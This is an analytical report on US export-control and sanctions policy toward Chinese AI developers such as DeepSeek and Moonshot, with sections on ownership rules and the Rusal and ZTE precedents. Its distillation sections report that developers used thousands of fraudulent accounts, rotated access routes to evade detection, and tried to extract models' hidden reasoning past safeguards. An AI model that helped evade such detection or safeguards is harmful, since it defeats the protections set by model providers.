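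Government bodies reacted first by banning DeepSeek's app from their own devices, which left everyone else free to use it. The US Navy, NASA and Texas did so within days, and New York and Virginia followed in February. They were worried mainly about data, because DeepSeek stored users' information in China, according to its privacy policy. China's foreign ministry responded that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally.

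Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed banning all imports of Chinese AI technology, with up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood proposed the narrower No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. They cited researchers at the security firm Feroot, who had found code on DeepSeek's login page that could send user information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. Neither bill became law on its own in 2025, but the defense act passed that December banned DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's AI from Pentagon systems.

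*DeepSeek Unmasked*, published by the House China committee on April 16, 2025, accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers to suit the Communist Party, copying American models and using tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. The committee asked mainly for tighter chip controls. The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China that month, then agreed to allow them again in July.

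DeepSeek's researchers responded to the copying accusation in September, in material published with their *Nature* paper on R1. They said they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though some web pages in their training data probably contained text written by OpenAI's models.

In June 2025, a senior State Department official made more serious allegations, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The official also said DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in the Chinese military's procurement records. DeepSeek did not reply, and Nvidia said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800 chips. The official did not ask for any particular measure and would not say whether sanctions were coming.

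This evidence is hard to judge because the official was anonymous and published no documents. The procurement records are also weaker evidence than they seem, because DeepSeek releases its models as open weights, which an army contractor can install without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. The claim that DeepSeek *willingly* helped needs other evidence, which may be classified.

In December 2025, Republican lawmakers led by John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, asked the Pentagon to put DeepSeek on the 1260H List. DeepSeek was apparently not among the companies the Pentagon added in June 2026.

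| Measure or proposal in 2025 | Restrict use in America or designate DeepSeek? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on government devices | Restrict use | In force in several agencies and states |
| Hawley's bill on Chinese AI imports | Restrict use | Did not become law that year |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Restrict use | Congress passed a narrower ban for the Pentagon |
| House China committee's report | Neither; it sought mainly tighter chip controls | Government restricted the H20, then reversed itself |
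| State Department official's allegations | Neither, but they could support designation | No public action |
| Lawmakers' letter to the Pentagon | Designate (1260H List) | Apparently not listed |
| Interagency committee's approval | Designate (Entity List) | Not published as of June 2026 |

Almost all the measures that took effect restricted government staff's use of DeepSeek. Those rules protect American data but do little to slow DeepSeek's work in Hangzhou.

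### The listing that Commerce did not publish

The information in the last row of the table became public only on June 16, 2026. According to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration had held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

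The committee consists of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes Treasury. It can add a company by majority vote, without giving the company a hearing beforehand. The decision has no legal effect until BIS publishes the name in the Federal Register, and American suppliers may not know about it before then. A listing usually follows the committee's approval (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*), so DeepSeek was one administrative step away from being listed.

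The other companies included at least 75 Chinese firms working in advanced chip production, chipmaking equipment or AI modeling, one source told Reuters. Several had allegedly supplied Russian drones that came down in Poland in September 2025. Officials had also identified dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, but BIS did not list them either.

Several people told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who runs BIS, had been avoiding new Chinese listings since late 2025. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay and said it used many tools "on a daily basis". It had added nobody to the list since October. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, said this was the longest gap in more than a decade.

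Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian urged Washington to stop "weaponizing" trade and technology, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). The state-run newspaper's headline quoted experts who called the reported delay in blacklisting DeepSeek a positive signal for relations.

### The July 2026 charges against Moonshot

A month later, Washington turned its attention to Moonshot, a Beijing startup. On July 16, the company unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came close to the best American models. Some American businesses were already switching to Chinese models because they cost much less.

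On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration would examine leading Chinese open-weight models for stolen intellectual property. If it found theft, he said, "we have the ability to sanction them" (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). That week, officials also distanced themselves from a report that they were considering banning all Chinese open models.

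Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, named Moonshot the next day. He wrote on X that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Johnson (2026) notes in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that Kratsios gave no evidence and did not explain how the government knew. Moonshot did not respond to Johnson's request for comment before publication.

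Fable had only recently come out, and a model as large as K3 takes a long time to train, so Moonshot could probably have used Fable's answers only in the later stages of training. Those stages matter a great deal for reasoning and coding, but Fable's answers are unlikely to account for everything K3 can do.

Kratsios also wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used more of them in Thailand. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that he regarded this as a breach of US export rules. Smuggling servers would clearly violate those rules, but renting time on chips in a Thai data center might not. In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses for sales of AI chips to third-party data centers in five more countries, including Thailand, which suggests that the old rules had left a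 gap (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that cost less than American ones. He was arguing against a ban, not denying that Moonshot had the chips. He also has a commercial interest, since cheap open models give more companies a reason to buy Nvidia's hardware.

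In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" Chinese distillation (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). In October, members of both parties proposed a bill telling NIST to help companies counter the practice (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). But in mid-October the government had still not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The sanctions on Zhisuan four days later were over stolen files. By early December, there was still no public sign that the government had designated DeepSeek or Moonshot.

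### Is distillation theft of a trade secret?

Bessent spoke of sanctions for "theft". The act written for that purpose, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), covers only trade secrets, so it could apply to Moonshot only if what Moonshot took qualifies as a trade secret.

A company that distills a model sees only the kind of answers that any customer gets, whereas someone who commits an ordinary theft like Ding's copies confidential files. US trade-secret law also generally allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. On this view, a Chinese developer that breaks Anthropic's terms of service has broken a contract, for which Anthropic can sue, but has not stolen a secret. The Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026), which covered the Zhisuan sanctions, similarly called the legal status of distillation less clear than that of ordinary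 trade-secret theft.

American developers reply that the companies doing this are not ordinary customers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It later accused Alibaba of using 25,000 such accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks. Using a false account is a form of misrepresentation, which trade-secret law treats as an improper way to obtain information.

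In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court accepted a comparable argument. A company let the public look up life-insurance quotes on its website, and a rival used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. The court held that taking so many quotes could amount to stealing the database behind them, even though each quote was public. The comparison only partly helps Anthropic, because Compulife's rival had rebuilt part of the database, while a distilled model has different weights and reproduces only some of the original's behavior.

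The government would have a better case over a model's hidden reasoning. Developers often conceal the full text a model writes while working through a problem, partly so that rivals cannot train on it, which makes it look much more like a secret the owner has tried to protect. Anthropic reported in October that distillers were trying to extract this material from Claude, according to Zhou, and OpenAI had made the same complaint about DeepSeek in 2025. If officials can prove that a company used deception to extract a model's hidden reasoning, PAIPA may well apply.

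Proof is a separate problem. Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. Such traces can show that a model learned from Claude's writing, but a developer can pick up that writing from the internet without opening an account. Account records, payments and network addresses would be better evidence, though even these may show less than the headline numbers suggest. In Anthropic's February breakdown, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000, less than 1 percent of the total.

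Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, proposes getting around the argument by sanctioning industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself, because every AI developer uses the technique and nobody could enforce a ban. He also thinks distillation explains less of China's progress than policymakers in Washington believe, citing DeepSeek's own advances in training. Sanctioning only the fraud is sensible policy, since it separates Moonshot's alleged conduct from what American companies do every day. But it does not fully solve the legal problem, because under PAIPA fraud counts only if it was used to obtain a trade secret.

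Another objection is that the accusation is unfair, because American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, mostly without permission, and many of those people are suing them. That does not make using false accounts legal, but it will make it harder for Washington to persuade other countries that Moonshot committed theft.

BIS can put a company on the Entity List without showing theft. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) calls for adding Chinese companies implicated in distillation to the list.

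### Would a listing hurt them?

US export controls already bar DeepSeek and Moonshot from buying Nvidia's best chips, because the controls cover all of China. Adding the companies to the Entity List would extend the restrictions to almost all other US-controlled goods and software, including weaker chips that Washington sometimes allows into China. In December 2025, for example, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, but a listed company would be unlikely to be approved.

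The listing would not stop Americans from running DeepSeek's models or paying for its service, though Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* warned that it would also affect American companies and users.

A listing also warns suppliers about a customer, but that warning is least useful for a well-known company like DeepSeek. One of Reuters' sources argued that lesser-known companies matter more, because American suppliers may not know what they do. If DeepSeek has been buying through shell companies, as the State Department official alleged, listing it would not expose them. BIS would have to find and list the intermediaries, which Luck compared to a game of "whack-a-mole".

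Zhipu is the best available test of how an Entity List entry would affect DeepSeek or Moonshot. It spent most of two years on the list and still kept pace with unlisted Chinese rivals. This suggests that a listing alone would only inconvenience DeepSeek or Moonshot, though one company is thin evidence and Zhipu had generous state backing. The blocking sanctions that Bessent hinted at would be more serious, because Americans would have to stop paying either company altogether.

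### What the delay bought

One defense of holding back the DeepSeek listing is that it gave Washington something to bargain with, since a threat can be worth more than a punishment that can be used only once. This works only if Beijing knows about the threat and believes it. The government kept the approved package secret, and nobody has shown that American negotiators mentioned it or got anything for it.

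The available accounts describe caution more than bargaining. China controls most of the world's supply of processed rare earths and showed in October 2025 that it would restrict them. It also retaliates against smaller measures. On June 22, 2026, it barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies in response to the Pentagon's expansion of the 1260H List, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Two of the ten, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are part of the American effort to replace Chinese rare earths. If Beijing reacts this way to the list with the weakest legal force, officials had reason to expect a stronger response to 100 additions to the Entity List at once.

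Luck thought the delay was probably letting American technology reach adversaries. The delay also weakened any incentive for DeepSeek to change its behavior, because a company that escapes a listing through a trade truce learns that being listed depends on relations between Washington and Beijing, whatever it does about chips or military customers.

BIS did blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling chips to China, in November under domestic pressure. A scandal over Nvidia's ties to the company had led lawmakers to ask why BIS had never listed it. Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department, saying "Commerce had the pen". Trump defended Lutnick, saying he was careful not to upset China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Trump was talking about one company, but this is the closest any official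 has come to confirming on the record why listings stalled.

On November 23, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) explains that BIS cited a "significant risk" of chip diversion without saying that any had occurred. One of the companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and promised to use all legal avenues. BIS had now listed part of a major Chinese AI developer's group, though outside China and over chips rather than models.

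Days before the announcement, Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill that would have given Commerce 30 days to decide on Megaspeed. A similar deadline for DeepSeek would force the administration to publish the listing or defend its refusal, but it would also let Congress decide the timing of a dispute with Beijing.

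## Does a designation also cover subsidiaries and affiliates?

An Entity List entry generally covers only the company it names. When BIS listed Alibaba's subsidiary Apex in November 2026, the rest of the Alibaba group could still buy American goods. An OFAC block also covers companies that the target owns, including some that OFAC doesn't know about.

### The 50 percent rule

OFAC's current guidance, *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. OFAC adds together the stakes of all blocked owners, even if it blocked them under different programs.

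Suppose that Redpine AI, the invented Hangzhou developer, is not on any list, but OFAC has blocked two of its shareholders, an arms maker with 30 percent of the shares and a Russian bank with 25 percent. Together they own 55 percent, so Redpine is blocked, even if neither could outvote the other shareholders alone and the two have never spoken. An American bank has to freeze Redpine's account even though a search for "Redpine" on the SDN List finds nothing.

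Longer chains can produce odd results, because a stake held through another company counts only if that company is itself at least half owned by blocked persons. Now suppose that Redpine is the blocked party. It owns 49 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a data center business. Redpine owns the other 40 percent of the data center business directly. Its economic share of the business is:

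0.49 × 60% + 40% = 69.4%

But the data center business is not blocked. Redpine's stake in the holding company is just under the 50 percent threshold, so OFAC ignores the holding company's 60 percent stake and counts only Redpine's direct 40 percent. If Redpine bought one more percentage point of the holding company, both the holding company and the data center business would be blocked. The law firm Davis Polk uses the same percentages to show how a company can avoid being blocked.

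The rule can also apply to a company in which the blocked person has a fairly small interest. In an OFAC example reprinted in Miller & Chevalier's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule*, a blocked person owns half of one company, which owns half of a second. The second company is blocked, even though the blocked person's economic share of it is only 25 percent.

Under the rule, blocking a company does not block its owner or the owner's other companies. If OFAC blocked DeepSeek, the hedge fund High-Flyer would not automatically be blocked, even though Liang Wenfeng founded both. But blocking Liang himself would also block every company of which he owns at least half.

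### Control without ownership

A company is not blocked under the 50 percent rule if a blocked person owns 40 percent of it and picks all its directors. OFAC still advises caution with such companies because it may designate them later. Americans can't use such a company as a go-between to deal with the blocked person, or enter a contract with it that the blocked person signs on its behalf. Davis Polk describes the ownership test as a deliberate choice of clarity over the widest possible reach.

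OFAC has recently made that line less clear. In June 2025 it fined GVA Capital, a California venture firm, $215,988,868 for managing an American investment for the Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov after he was blocked. The fine was the maximum the law allowed, according to King & Spalding. OFAC had also frozen Heritage Trust, a Delaware trust with more than $1 billion in assets, because it found that Kerimov had kept an interest in it behind "a complex series of legal structures and front persons", according to Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*.

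In March 2026, OFAC turned the reasoning in these cases into guidance on sham transactions. WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* (2026) describes the guidance as OFAC's plainest instruction yet to look beyond shareholdings. Davis Polk's lawyers find it hard to reconcile with a rule based only on ownership, because it relies on where the money originally came from and who can still influence its use, without requiring evidence that the blocked person still owns anything. An American company can therefore no longer assume that a customer is safe just because a blocked person owns only 49 percent of it, especially if that stake shrank just before or after the designation.

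### Why the investment ban does not spread

OFAC's *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions*, a set of published answers, confirms that the 50 percent rule does not apply to companies listed only under the investment ban. The ban covers a subsidiary only if the subsidiary's exact name is also on Treasury's list.

A blocking order freezes a target's "property and interests in property", and the commentary *OFAC Chinese Military Companies FAQ 857* explains that the 50 percent rule is OFAC's interpretation of that phrase. OFAC treats a blocked majority owner as having an interest in everything its company holds. The investment ban freezes no property, so the rule does not apply to it.

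Under Trump's original order, Treasury said it intended to list every company with public securities that a listed company controlled or owned at least half of, according to Baker McKenzie. Under Biden's order, Treasury may list such companies, and the restrictions don't apply to them until it does. This spares index funds from tracing the owners of thousands of Chinese companies, but it also allows a listed group to raise money from American investors through a subsidiary that Treasury has not yet listed.

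### The BIS Affiliates Rule

BIS long took a similar approach to the Entity List. An entry covered a company's branches in the same country but not its subsidiaries or any other company "legally distinct" from it. A listed company could register a new subsidiary and order American goods through it until BIS noticed and listed the subsidiary too.

On September 29, 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to foreign companies owned 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, gives the example of a company with two listed shareholders, one holding 35 percent and the other 15 percent. Their combined stake is 50 percent, so exporters need a license and must follow the stricter of the two owners' terms. The rule also covers a listed Chinese company's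 sales office in Malaysia, which BIS's previous approach usually left out.

The rule is stricter than OFAC's in one way. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of its customer but can't find out how much, it must apply for a license or find an exception. A minority stake, or shared board members, is a warning sign the exporter must investigate. Exporters are liable even if they did not know who owned the customer.

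Estimates of the rule's reach vary:

| Source | Already on the Entity List | Companies the rule would add |
|---|---|---|
| WireScreen (2025) | About 1,300 parties connected to China | More than 20,000 in China |
| Kharon | 3,396 parties worldwide | Thousands, in nearly 100 jurisdictions |
| Sayari's *BIS50* (2025) | Not given | Tens of thousands worldwide |

All three companies sell data on who owns whom, so they benefit when exporters worry about hidden owners. But the gap in the old rules was clearly large. In the summer of 2025, Huawei alone had 131 majority-owned subsidiaries outside the Entity List's restrictions, according to The Wire China. Some unlisted subsidiaries were also doing the work that had put their parent on the list. Kharon found that subsidiaries of Shanghai Suochen, an engineering software company, had themselves dealt with the Chinese military.

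BIS expected the change to bring only about 170 more Entity List license applications a year. That is hard to reconcile with 20,000 more companies being covered, unless most of them buy little from the United States or their suppliers would stop selling to them rather than apply for a license. The second explanation seems likely for many of the companies, since BIS would probably refuse the license.

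The rule was in force for six weeks. BIS suspended it for one year from November 10, 2025, during the trade truce that followed China's limits on rare-earth exports. Just before the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it until January 10, 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), without giving a reason.

### Parents, contracts and overseas units

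These rules are based on the assumption that whoever runs a company owns its shares. Many Chinese technology groups separate control from ownership, because China restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses. A group that wants foreign investors typically sells them shares in a parent company in the Cayman Islands. The founder or a few trusted employees formally own the Chinese company that holds the operating licenses. That company, known as a variable interest entity, signs contracts that give the parent its profits and the right to run it.

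Alibaba and Baidu both use this structure. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, is the registered owner of almost all of Baidu Netcom, the company that runs its search website. If OFAC blocked only Baidu's Cayman parent, the 50 percent rule would cover the subsidiaries whose shares the parent owns, but not Baidu Netcom if ownership is judged by shares alone.

That gap is probably narrower than it looks. OFAC's guidance defines a property interest to include "interests of any nature whatsoever", and a contractual right to a company's profits is an interest of some kind, so an American who paid Baidu Netcom could be accused of dealing in the parent's property. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) says companies must now assess practical control and "economic reality" as well as percentages. Few banks would want to be the test case, and OFAC could settle the matter by designating the operating company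 too.

OFAC would make a more serious mistake by naming only the operating company, because the Cayman parent would not be blocked and Americans could legally keep trading its shares. Treasury left a similar gap in 2021 when it listed SenseTime's Hong Kong company but not its Cayman parent.

| List | Unlisted company that the target at least half owns | Unlisted company that the target controls only by contract |
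|---|---|---|
| SDN List | Blocked | Not automatically blocked, but risky to deal with |
| NS-MBS List | Blocked if the owner's entry includes a freeze | Same as for the SDN List if the entry includes a freeze |
| NS-CMIC List | Not covered | Not covered |
| Entity List, with the Affiliates Rule suspended | Not covered | Not covered |
| Entity List, with the Affiliates Rule in force | License needed | Exporter must investigate first |

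The row on the NS-MBS List is based partly on an analogy with a Russia-related program that also lets officials choose among several sanctions. Under that program, OFAC said that an asset freeze extends to subsidiaries but milder measures do not, according to FindKnowDo's *OFAC Issues New and Amended Guidance on CAATSA*.

The 50 percent rule applies wherever a company is registered, so a developer would not escape it by moving its parent company to Singapore. If a blocked founder owns 60 percent of the Singapore parent, the parent is blocked, and so is any entity in which it owns at least 50 percent. The move might help with rules that depend on where a company is headquartered.

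Many Chinese developers have units abroad that rent computing power. Blocking a developer would immediately block its wholly owned unit in Malaysia too, and an American cloud company would have to cut that unit off. The Entity List covers fewer subsidiaries while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. BIS listed Zhipu together with several subsidiaries, but the listing would not cover a new subsidiary in Malaysia. This gap matters more for ordinary servers, networking equipment and software than for the best AI chips, because other export rules for those chips already cover foreign units of Chinese companies.

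The Affiliates Rule would not have made it unnecessary to list Apex, because Alibaba itself is not on the Entity List.

### What happens to a blocked fund's startups

Venture funds usually hold small stakes in many companies, so blocking a fund rarely blocks the companies it invests in. MiraclePlus, the Beijing incubator the State Department sanctioned over its ties to Zhisuan, has invested in more than 500 startups. Huxiu's *VC机构奇绩被美国制裁* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the case, reports that MiraclePlus agreed to pay 5.026 million yuan (about $700,000) for 7 percent of Zhisuan.

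MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan. China's company register lists Linwei Ding as Zhisuan's only shareholder, but the file in his US criminal case includes a signed investment agreement from November 2023. Huxiu suggests that the two sides may have signed the deal but never completed it.

The State Department also named two of MiraclePlus's yuan funds, Phase I and Phase II. This was probably necessary because a fund's manager often owns only a small share of it, while outside investors own the rest. Blocking the manager alone might have left both funds unblocked. The department also listed Zhiyuan Enterprise, which would have been blocked anyway because Phase I wholly owns it, but the listing makes the company easier for banks to find.

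Suppose Phase II owns 7 percent of a robotics startup in Shenzhen. The startup is not blocked, so Americans can buy its robots, work for it and invest in it. But they cannot deal with the fund itself without OFAC's permission. An American company that bought the whole startup for $100 million would need that permission to pay the fund its $7 million. An American venture firm that joined a new funding round would normally need it too, because it would sign an agreement with the existing shareholders, including the fund.

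The startup could ask a Chinese investor to buy out the fund in yuan, with no American involved. But the fund would have to agree to sell, and it could hold out for a good price if it knew an American buyer was waiting. A startup that raises money and sells only in China can ignore most of this. As Huxiu points out, it can still legally take yuan from MiraclePlus.

Americans may cut ties out of caution even where the law does not require it. Huxiu reports that some American companies suspended work with Chinese partners over the US outbound investment rules, even though the rules did not apply to those partners. MiraclePlus's dollar funds are not on the list, but their American investors and banks may still decide to leave. A founder with similar seed offers from MiraclePlus and another investor now has a reason to choose the other investor, particularly if the startup hopes to sell to Americans.

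### Is ownership the right test?

The main argument for an ownership test is that a listed company can cheaply register new subsidiaries, which officials are slow to add to the list. Without the test, officials have to track down each one, and BIS admitted that it had spent "substantial efforts" doing so. Checking for the listed company's name can also miss subsidiaries. Sayari's *Hikvision Corporate Network* notes that some of Hikvision's subsidiaries don't have "Hikvision" in their names.

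Everyone who has to check ownership bears the cost. BIS argued that exporters already trace ownership to comply with OFAC's rule and could reuse that work. This argument is fair for a large bank or chipmaker, which probably pays for an ownership database, but less convincing for a small distributor in Malaysia that resells American network equipment and has never had to think about the SDN List. Chinese ownership records can also be hard to obtain, and an honest mistake is still a violation under the Affiliates Rule.

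A fixed threshold also gives owners a reason to restructure. A blocked founder with 51 percent of a company can sell 2 percent to a friend and keep running it. OFAC accepts that a sale can free a company from the rule if it is genuine and takes place entirely outside US jurisdiction, though money already frozen in the United States stays frozen until OFAC releases it. Sometimes the US government wants the owner to sell, as when Oleg Deripaska cut his stake in Rusal's parent. Real sales are hard to tell from fake ones, and OFAC's 2026 guidance is meant to help with this, but it makes the rule more complicated.

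The European Union and Britain consider control as well as ownership, so a sanctioned owner is less able to free a subsidiary from sanctions by selling a few shares. But control can be very hard to define. In *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust* (2023), an English appeal judge remarked that the British test might make Vladimir Putin the controller of every company in Russia. The same reasoning would make Xi Jinping the controller of every company in China.

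The ownership test seems the better default for AI developers. China has only a few frontier developers, and their main operating companies are easy to identify, so officials can individually name those controlled by contract rather than ownership. An automatic rule is most useful against the obscure subsidiaries that a developer sets up after it is listed. BIS will have no such rule until at least January 10, 2027.

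## What happened when the United States cut off Rusal, ZTE and Huawei?

Since 2018, the United States has cut off three very large foreign companies in different ways. It blocked the Russian aluminum producer Rusal, banned all exports to the Chinese telecoms group ZTE, and put Huawei on the Entity List before adding a much wider rule on chips. Rusal and ZTE settled within months, but Huawei never settled, and its revenue is almost back to its peak. No major AI developer has faced a measure as severe as the ZTE ban, so these cases are some of the best evidence of how such a measure would affect one.

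### Rusal

On April 6, 2018, OFAC blocked seven Russian oligarchs and 12 companies they owned or controlled. One of the seven was Oleg Deripaska, who owned about 70 percent of En+, the holding company that controlled Rusal. OFAC blocked Rusal only because En+ owned or controlled it, and didn't accuse Rusal of wrongdoing.

Rusal was the largest aluminum producer outside China and supplied about 6 percent of the world total, so buyers rushed to find other suppliers. Aluminum reached $2,718 a tonne in London on April 19, and Mining Weekly (2018) put the rise since the start of the month at more than 30 percent. The Comex exchange in Chicago removed Rusal's aluminum from its list of approved brands on April 11, and the London Metal Exchange restricted new deliveries of it from April 17.

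Europe's biggest worry was Aughinish, a Rusal refinery in Ireland that turns bauxite ore into alumina, the powder smelters use to make aluminum. According to Argus Media, the mining company Rio Tinto sold bauxite to Aughinish and got alumina from it for its own smelters in Iceland and France. A smelter that runs out of alumina has to shut down, and restarting it is slow and expensive. On April 13, Rio Tinto said it was declaring force majeure on some Rusal contracts, claiming that events beyond its control prevented it from honoring them. OFAC later told Congress that Rusal's subsidiaries in the United States, Ireland, Sweden, Jamaica and Guinea would have faced "imminent closure" without exemptions from the sanctions.

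OFAC had given Americans two months to wind down their business with Rusal but had required them to put any payments to the company into blocked accounts, so Rusal had little reason to deliver. European leaders lobbied President Trump to ease the sanctions, according to the Oman Observer's *US extends deadline for Rusal sanctions, aluminium prices dive*. On April 23, 17 days after the block, Treasury issued a much more generous general license, and aluminum prices dropped at once. The license allowed Americans to maintain existing business with Rusal until October 23, and Treasury promised not to penalize foreigners for doing the same. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin attributed the decision to "the impact on our partners and allies" (Crowell & Moring 2018).

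OFAC kept extending the licenses for dealings with Rusal while it negotiated with the company. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *OFAC Extends Expiration Date of General Licenses Related to EN+ and RUSAL* (2018) announced an extension to November 12, and WorldECR's *OFAC extends deadline for dealings with RUSAL and EN+ Group* (2018) reports a second extension, to December 12. The last licenses ran until January 28, 2019.

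These extensions kept the plants open, but they were too short for customers who wanted contracts for the following year. In the fourth quarter, Rusal sold 12 percent less aluminum than a year earlier, and its profit fell by two-thirds to $149 million. Sales of value-added products, such as special alloys, fell by almost a third from the previous quarter. RUSAL's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2018* (2019) attributes much of this to the short extensions. The damage lasted into 2019, after the sanctions had ended.

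| Rusal | 2017 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum sold (million tonnes) | 3.96 | 3.67 | −7.2% |
| Average London aluminum price (per tonne) | $1,968 | $2,110 | +7.2% |
| Revenue (billion) | $9.97 | $10.28 | +3.1% |
| Net profit (billion) | $1.22 | $1.70 | +39.0% |
| Cash from operations (billion) | $1.70 | $0.68 | −60.0% |

Rusal's revenue and net profit rose in the year of the sanctions, partly because aluminum prices were higher. The sanctions temporarily raised prices, which offset some of the sales Rusal lost because of them. But excluding Rusal's stake in the mining company Norilsk Nickel and some one-off items, profit fell by 20.5 percent. The drop in Rusal's cash is probably a better sign of the strain, since the company kept its smelters running at 96 percent of capacity while it sold less metal.

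### Who yielded over Rusal?

OFAC removed Rusal, En+ and a related power company from the SDN List on January 27, 2019. In return, Deripaska cut his stake in En+ from about 70 percent to 44.95 percent. He can vote no more than 35 percent of the shares, and eight of the 12 En+ directors must be independent of him. En+ and Rusal also have to send OFAC their board minutes and certify every month that they are keeping to the deal.

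Deripaska received no cash for his shares. The Russian state bank VTB took some that he had pledged as collateral, and he gave others to a charitable foundation. The commodity trader Glencore swapped its Rusal shares for a stake in En+, which diluted Deripaska's stake. Deripaska himself stayed on the SDN List, and any dividends from En+ go into a blocked account. The Moscow Times reported that En+ had lost more than half its market value in a year.

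Critics thought Treasury had given up too much. The House voted 362 to 53 to keep the sanctions, but the vote was mainly symbolic because the measure had already failed in the Senate (Fortune, 2019). One concern was that shareholders friendly to Deripaska could bring the votes on his side above 50 percent, according to the Lincoln Daily News' *Questions linger over Deripaska's Rusal influence*. OFAC had tried to prevent this by giving an independent third party the votes of several shareholders with ties to him. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group that studies Russian interference, found it difficult to say whether OFAC could have bargained harder.

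Both sides gave something up in the deal. OFAC told Congress that it had wanted to end Deripaska's control of the companies, and by that standard it largely succeeded. But it had announced the April sanctions as a response to Russia's actions in Ukraine and Syria and its attempts to subvert Western democracies. Treasury did not publicly name divestment as Rusal's way off the list until April 23, when it was already relaxing the deadline. Rusal had no way to change Russian foreign policy, so the deal addressed its ownership instead.

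### ZTE

The ban on ZTE harmed the company much faster. ZTE was China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment and the fourth-largest seller of smartphones in the United States. In March 2017, it agreed to pay a $1.19 billion penalty for conspiring for years to break the US embargo on Iran, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*. BIS also imposed a seven-year export ban but suspended it as long as ZTE kept to the settlement.

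ZTE had assured the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in two letters that it was disciplining 39 employees involved in the scheme. According to BIS, ZTE admitted on March 6, 2018, that the letters contained false statements. ZTE had paid many of these employees bonuses. BIS activated the ban on April 15.

This kind of ban, called a denial order, is harsher than the Entity List, which at least lets suppliers apply for licenses. The order covered even ordinary electronic parts and commercial software, according to *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). Like the Entity List, it applied to foreign suppliers of American items.

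American companies provided an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, according to JD Supra. ZTE could presumably have replaced many of them in time, but its phones used Qualcomm processors, and it couldn't sell a phone without a processor. It also needed Google's permission to install the Play Store and other Google apps. On May 9, 24 days after the order, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped, although it still had cash and about 75,000 employees.

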